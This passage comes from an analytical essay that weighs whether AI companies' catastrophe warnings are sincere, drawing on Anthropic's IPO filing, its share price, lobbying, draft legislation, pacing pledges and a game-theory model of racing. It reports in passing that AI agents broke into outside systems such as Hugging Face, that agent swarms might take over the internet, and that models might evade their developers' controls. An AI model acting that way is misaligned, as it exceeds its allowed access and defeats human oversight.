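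Adding a paragraph of warnings to the prospectus does Anthropic almost no harm by comparison. If Anthropic had left out extinction and a Claude model had then caused a disaster, lawyers would have quoted Hubinger's post in court. His post and Coxon's made it nearly compulsory to mention extinction, so the prospectus shouldn't count as a second, independent warning.

A company that tells investors its technology can do something it can't risks the same lawsuits, so the prospectus is better evidence than a blog post on matters of fact, such as the four break-ins. Companies have more freedom with opinions. The Supreme Court held in the Omnicare case of 2015 that a sincere statement of belief isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if it hides what the belief rests on. That is one reason prospectuses often say "we believe". Anthropic would have faced legal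 consequences for writing "we believe our technology could kill everyone" if it didn't believe that, whereas "concerns have been raised" is true as long as somebody at the company has raised them.

Unlike other kinds of exaggeration, overstating danger carries little legal risk, because shareholders who lose money can't easily complain that the warnings were too strong. This slightly supports the view that companies are overhyping AI. If investors see extinction risk as a sign of the technology's power, a company can boast more safely in the list of risks than anywhere else in the offering document.

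But companies can't protect themselves with vague warnings alone. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as a risk when it had already happened. So Anthropic had good legal reasons to say that its models had broken into real systems, not just that they might. It later admitted, in an amendment to the same filing and under the same law, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

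Given these incentives, a company would have listed the danger whether or not it believed in it. The sentence about humanity is therefore almost no evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), although Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) was right to call it "a doozy of a risk factor".

### What the share price shows

Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised about $81 billion, a record for an IPO, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed 17% higher that day, at about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) reported that they fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's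 *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue had grown 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which explains much of investors' enthusiasm for its shares. A critic could argue that the 94 pages of warnings they read also helped sell the shares. Either explanation predicts that the shares of a fast-growing AI company will be expensive, so the high price doesn't show which is right. And the danger from AI presumably didn't fall and then rise sharply over two weeks in November, as the price did.

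A share price is especially bad at measuring the risk of extinction. Suppose an investor expects $100 of Anthropic shares to be worth $150 in a few years and $100 in the bank to be worth $110. Now add a 10% chance that everyone dies first. The expected values fall to $135 and $99, but the shares are still the better choice by the same proportion, because extinction would make both investments worthless. Investors who believed Hubinger completely could therefore pay the same price as investors who didn't believe him at all. If many people expected the world to end soon, the effect would more likely show up in interest rates, since they would have less reason to save.

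Smaller disasters should affect the share price more, because shareholders would survive them. But shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a Claude model did $5 trillion of damage, more than twice what Anthropic is worth, most of the loss would fall on other people. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

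Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers could test the sales version of the hype account more directly by checking whether the price rises when someone at the company issues a new warning. They would need warnings that contain no other news. A warning about a model usually also reveals what the model can do, and may make new regulation more likely, so a rise or fall in the price could have several explanations.

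## What the companies ask of governments, and whether they slow down

If AI companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that keep competitors out, we would expect them to ask for laws that burden smaller rivals more than themselves. If they believe their warnings, they should accept laws that bind them, and many people would also expect them to stop building. Since 2023, most of the large companies have fought binding rules, Anthropic has supported some, and all of them have kept building.

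### From licences to fighting state laws

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't mention any particular law, so signing it committed them to little. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. This is the best early evidence for regulatory capture, because a licensing system can keep newcomers out, although Altman said licensing should spare small companies and open-source projects.

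Altman soon changed his mind. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. By 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, and OpenAI had asked Washington to shield developers from state AI laws. OpenAI was by then arguing against having a regulator, which a company would need if it wanted to capture one.

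The table covers the main American disputes. Several involve federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | In favour | Opposed it or sought weaker terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic got it weakened | The governor vetoed it |
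| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | In its final form, much the same companies as SB 53 | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version | Industry groups opposed it; the governor narrowed it | Law |
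| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | States, which could not have enforced their own AI rules | Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Anthropic | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Frontier developers, replacing state laws on frontier AI | Anthropic | AI safety advocates | Anthropic promised revisions |

None of the three state laws was aimed at start-ups, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that large AI companies want regulation in order to hold back smaller rivals. But complying would still take a larger share of revenue from a company just above a law's threshold than from a much bigger one. If writing safety plans and reporting incidents cost $5 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of it. Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, would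 spend less than a hundredth of 1% of a year's revenue at that rate. Still, that is a small advantage for a company to gain from years of warning about extinction.

Amodei gave his own account of these disputes in a long post on 7 December, translated in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He writes that SB 1047 could never have passed unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, so he drafted alternatives, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He says one investor threatened him like a mafia boss. California adopted several of Anthropic's proposals, and the final bill no longer let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The governor vetoed it anyway, so nobody can tell whether the concessions won any support.

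His account of the RAISE Act is more generous to Anthropic. In June 2026 he listed it among the laws the company had helped pass. A year earlier, though, his co-founder Jack Clark had said that Anthropic had no official position on the bill, and that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. We wouldn't expect a firm trying to crush small companies to worry about them, but large firms often use that argument against rules they dislike themselves.

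OpenAI's president and Anthropic have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Alexander argues that a corporate plot to win favorable regulation by frightening people would be "incredibly dumb". A better reason to doubt a joint plot is that the supposed conspirators are spending millions to oppose each other's political efforts.

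The capture argument is more plausible when it is limited to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is true, but a company that sincerely thought its precautions were necessary would also want its competitors to take them.

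Amodei says he read the economic theory on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics' attempts to apply the theory to AI regulation make almost no sense. He is hardly neutral, and one policy he supports does burden competitors. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for tighter controls, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. His stated reason is that powerful AI in the hands of an autocracy could make repression permanent.

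### Anthropic's model law and its draft bill

In the June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier AI roughly as they regulate aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. That week, Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

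In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

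*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards for the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

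Anthropic's draft would have made the government show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the three state laws that Amodei had credited Anthropic with helping to pass.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it will settle for. In his December post, Amodei admitted that the pre-emption clause was too broad and that he hadn't read the draft. He defended going through the courts, arguing that having to justify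 each decision to a judge forces officials to be rigorous, and that they may become lax if they have unlimited power to block models.

He may be right about that, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators needed no standards. The draft is fairly good evidence for the complaint that AI companies want weak rules, but poor evidence for the complaint that they want rules to exclude competitors, because the provisions critics objected to would protect any frontier developer. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic had become more worried about what a hostile government might do to it, and the company did have reason to worry.

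### Disputes with the US government

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop military contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military. Anthropic sued, and by early June the dispute was reportedly easing.

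The company made a sacrifice by refusing, which is evidence that it sincerely held its belief about surveillance and weapons. But a company could hold that belief and still think extinction was science fiction. Amodei's December post is more relevant to catastrophic risk. In it, he claims that parts of the government were hostile to Anthropic partly because it had pushed for AI regulation. This is only his interpretation, but if it is right, asking for rules has hurt the company.

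Export controls have cost Anthropic money as well. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In June, the government's export order took Anthropic's best models off the market for more than two weeks. Only the first loss was voluntary, so it is better evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

### Calls to slow down

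On the day Anthropic published its June essay on recursive self-improvement, it said that being able to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, mocked a company that would issue such warnings and "then race ahead anyway". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who said the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

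Amodei (2026) was much more direct in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

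Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

Amodei offered to take some steps alone and made the rest depend on other companies or governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) added to the steps he offered to take alone.

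| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's | Anthropic alone (September) |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic alone (November) |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later models | Anthropic alone, as an experiment (November) |
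| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Other companies, with government help |
| Democracies coordinate with China and other authoritarian states | Governments, if they can verify compliance |

The delay is the biggest sacrifice among the steps Anthropic is taking alone. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and will extend the delay if its work on security and alignment isn't going well enough. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including several senior people who had been making its models more capable.

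But some of this also serves Anthropic's business. The delay is partly meant to protect the next model from theft, which any company would want. Amodei also announced the delay 11 days after the share offering. Karpf had said in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

The 14-day wait is a small concession. If Anthropic finished four frontier models a year, its researchers would go without the newest one for a total of eight weeks, during which they could still use the previous one. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also contrasted Amodei's appeals with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Six weeks of work now produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did before, so the delay holds back more progress than it once would have, but Anthropic would still be moving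 faster than it was in early 2025.

Karpf has a good objection to relying on evaluators inside the companies. The law requires banks to have supervisors on site and backs this with heavy fines. But an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fraction of what its staff earn, he argues, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. Amodei's answer is to require such evaluators by law at every frontier company. In November he also asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to slow development when safety work falls behind. In his new essay, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" that states could exceed in most areas (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals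 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### The cryptography findings

A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI had to respond to reports that the government wanted them to pause their cryptography research. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government systems, cited private disclosures from AI companies when it urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day the New York Times reported that the agency had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to pause their research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

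Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

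Accounts differ on whether the NSA ever asked for a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared what was happening to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later, the agency denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The NSA's public warning is better evidence that the weaknesses are real than the companies' statement is. The agency employs many mathematicians who can check such a claim, and stronger encryption makes its own spying harder. But it relied on what the companies told it, and outsiders can't check the findings while the methods are secret.

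The companies' statement doesn't look much like advertising. It said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and officials tried to calm people too, with one telling Axios that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Cryptocurrencies had plunged that week and cybersecurity shares had soared, so a company that wanted to cause alarm could easily have caused more. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years early. That costs money, and they would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were trivial.

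### Why a company that fears AI may still build it

The argument that adversaries will make the same discoveries anyway is a form of the race argument, which AI companies also use to justify building frontier models. Amodei's main version is about a race between countries. In a January essay summarised by Semafor, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

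An example with two companies shows how the argument works. Suppose the leaders of each company value a future without catastrophe at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. A company that leads the industry alone gets another 40, and two that share the lead get 20 each. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if both pause, 15% if only one builds and 20% if both build. If both build, each has an 80% chance of getting 120, for an expected value of 96. The other results follow in the same way.

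| | Company B pauses | Company B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 114, B gets 114 | A gets 85, B gets 119 |
| **Company A builds** | A gets 119, B gets 85 | A gets 96, B gets 96 |

A does better by building whether B pauses (119 instead of 114) or builds (96 instead of 85). B faces the same choice, so both build and get 96, though each would get 114 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, leaders keep building even though they sincerely see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

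The result depends on two assumptions that critics can dispute. One is that A's decision doesn't change the danger much once B is building. If A's building raised the risk from 15% to 30%, it would be worth only 84, compared with 85 for pausing, and A should stop. The other is that A's leaders care about winning. Without the bonus for leading, building would be worth 80 and pausing still 85, so a company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would stop.

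Amodei would answer that Anthropic makes the race safer by taking part. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its precautions. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. If A's participation lowered the risk from 15% to 12%, building would be worth 88 even to leaders who didn't care about winning. So the disagreement is largely about whether the benefit of making rivals safer outweighs the harm of speeding them up. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

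The critics who call this argument an excuse are right that it can justify almost anything. Each company's decision to build gives its rivals a reason to build, and all of them can say that stopping alone would be pointless. A company making the argument honestly has to name a level of danger at which it would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But early in 2026 the company dropped its promise to halt training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and adopted a looser policy of being transparent and matching rivals' safety efforts.

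A company with no fear of catastrophe would also build, so building does little to distinguish the two accounts. If the risk is zero in every box, building is worth 140 and pausing 120 when the rival pauses, and 120 and 100 when it doesn't. Suppose 90% of frontier companies that feared catastrophe would keep building, as would all of those that didn't fear it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's fear was sincere should lower that to about 47% after seeing it build. People whose fear would have made them stop also tend not to run frontier companies, so outsiders rarely see them stop.

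### What would be better evidence

A company that fears catastrophe gains from an agreement in which everybody pauses, because it moves from 96 to 114 in the example. One that thinks the danger is imaginary would gain nothing and lose sales because of the delay. Signing an enforceable agreement to pause would therefore be good evidence that a company's fear is sincere. A company gives up little by merely calling for one. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

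Companies have a legal reason to hesitate over a deal to slow down together, because competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break American antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of this may deter even useful cooperation. Lawfare describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and alerts the others, who pause similar models until it is safe to resume. The legal risk rises as companies commit themselves more firmly. A company that pauses on its own, without any agreement, faces little antitrust risk, so the law is a partial excuse for not having a pact but not for failing to slow down alone. A company that wanted a pact could also lobby for a specific antitrust exemption.

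Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a stricter test in June. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while letting everybody else use it. Howard said the frontier then couldn't advance, but it could if the second-best company used the model to build a better one. Although he doesn't want a slowdown himself, he argued that a company that says it wants one could start with its own research, and that Anthropic had done the opposite by keeping its best model for that work. The 14-day wait is a small step towards meeting his challenge. A wait of several months, confirmed by outside evaluators, would be much harder to dismiss.

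Lobbying could also provide better evidence in the coming months. Amodei has promised to support state and federal bills that fit his November principles. If Anthropic backed a bill that had a real chance of passing and let the government hold back Anthropic's own models, its support would be credible because the company would have something to lose. It would be a bad sign if the company kept praising strict rules in essays while its lobbyists weakened them in drafts. An earlier test may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its next model's security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Extending the delay while Google or OpenAI released something better would be a much bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the first six weeks.
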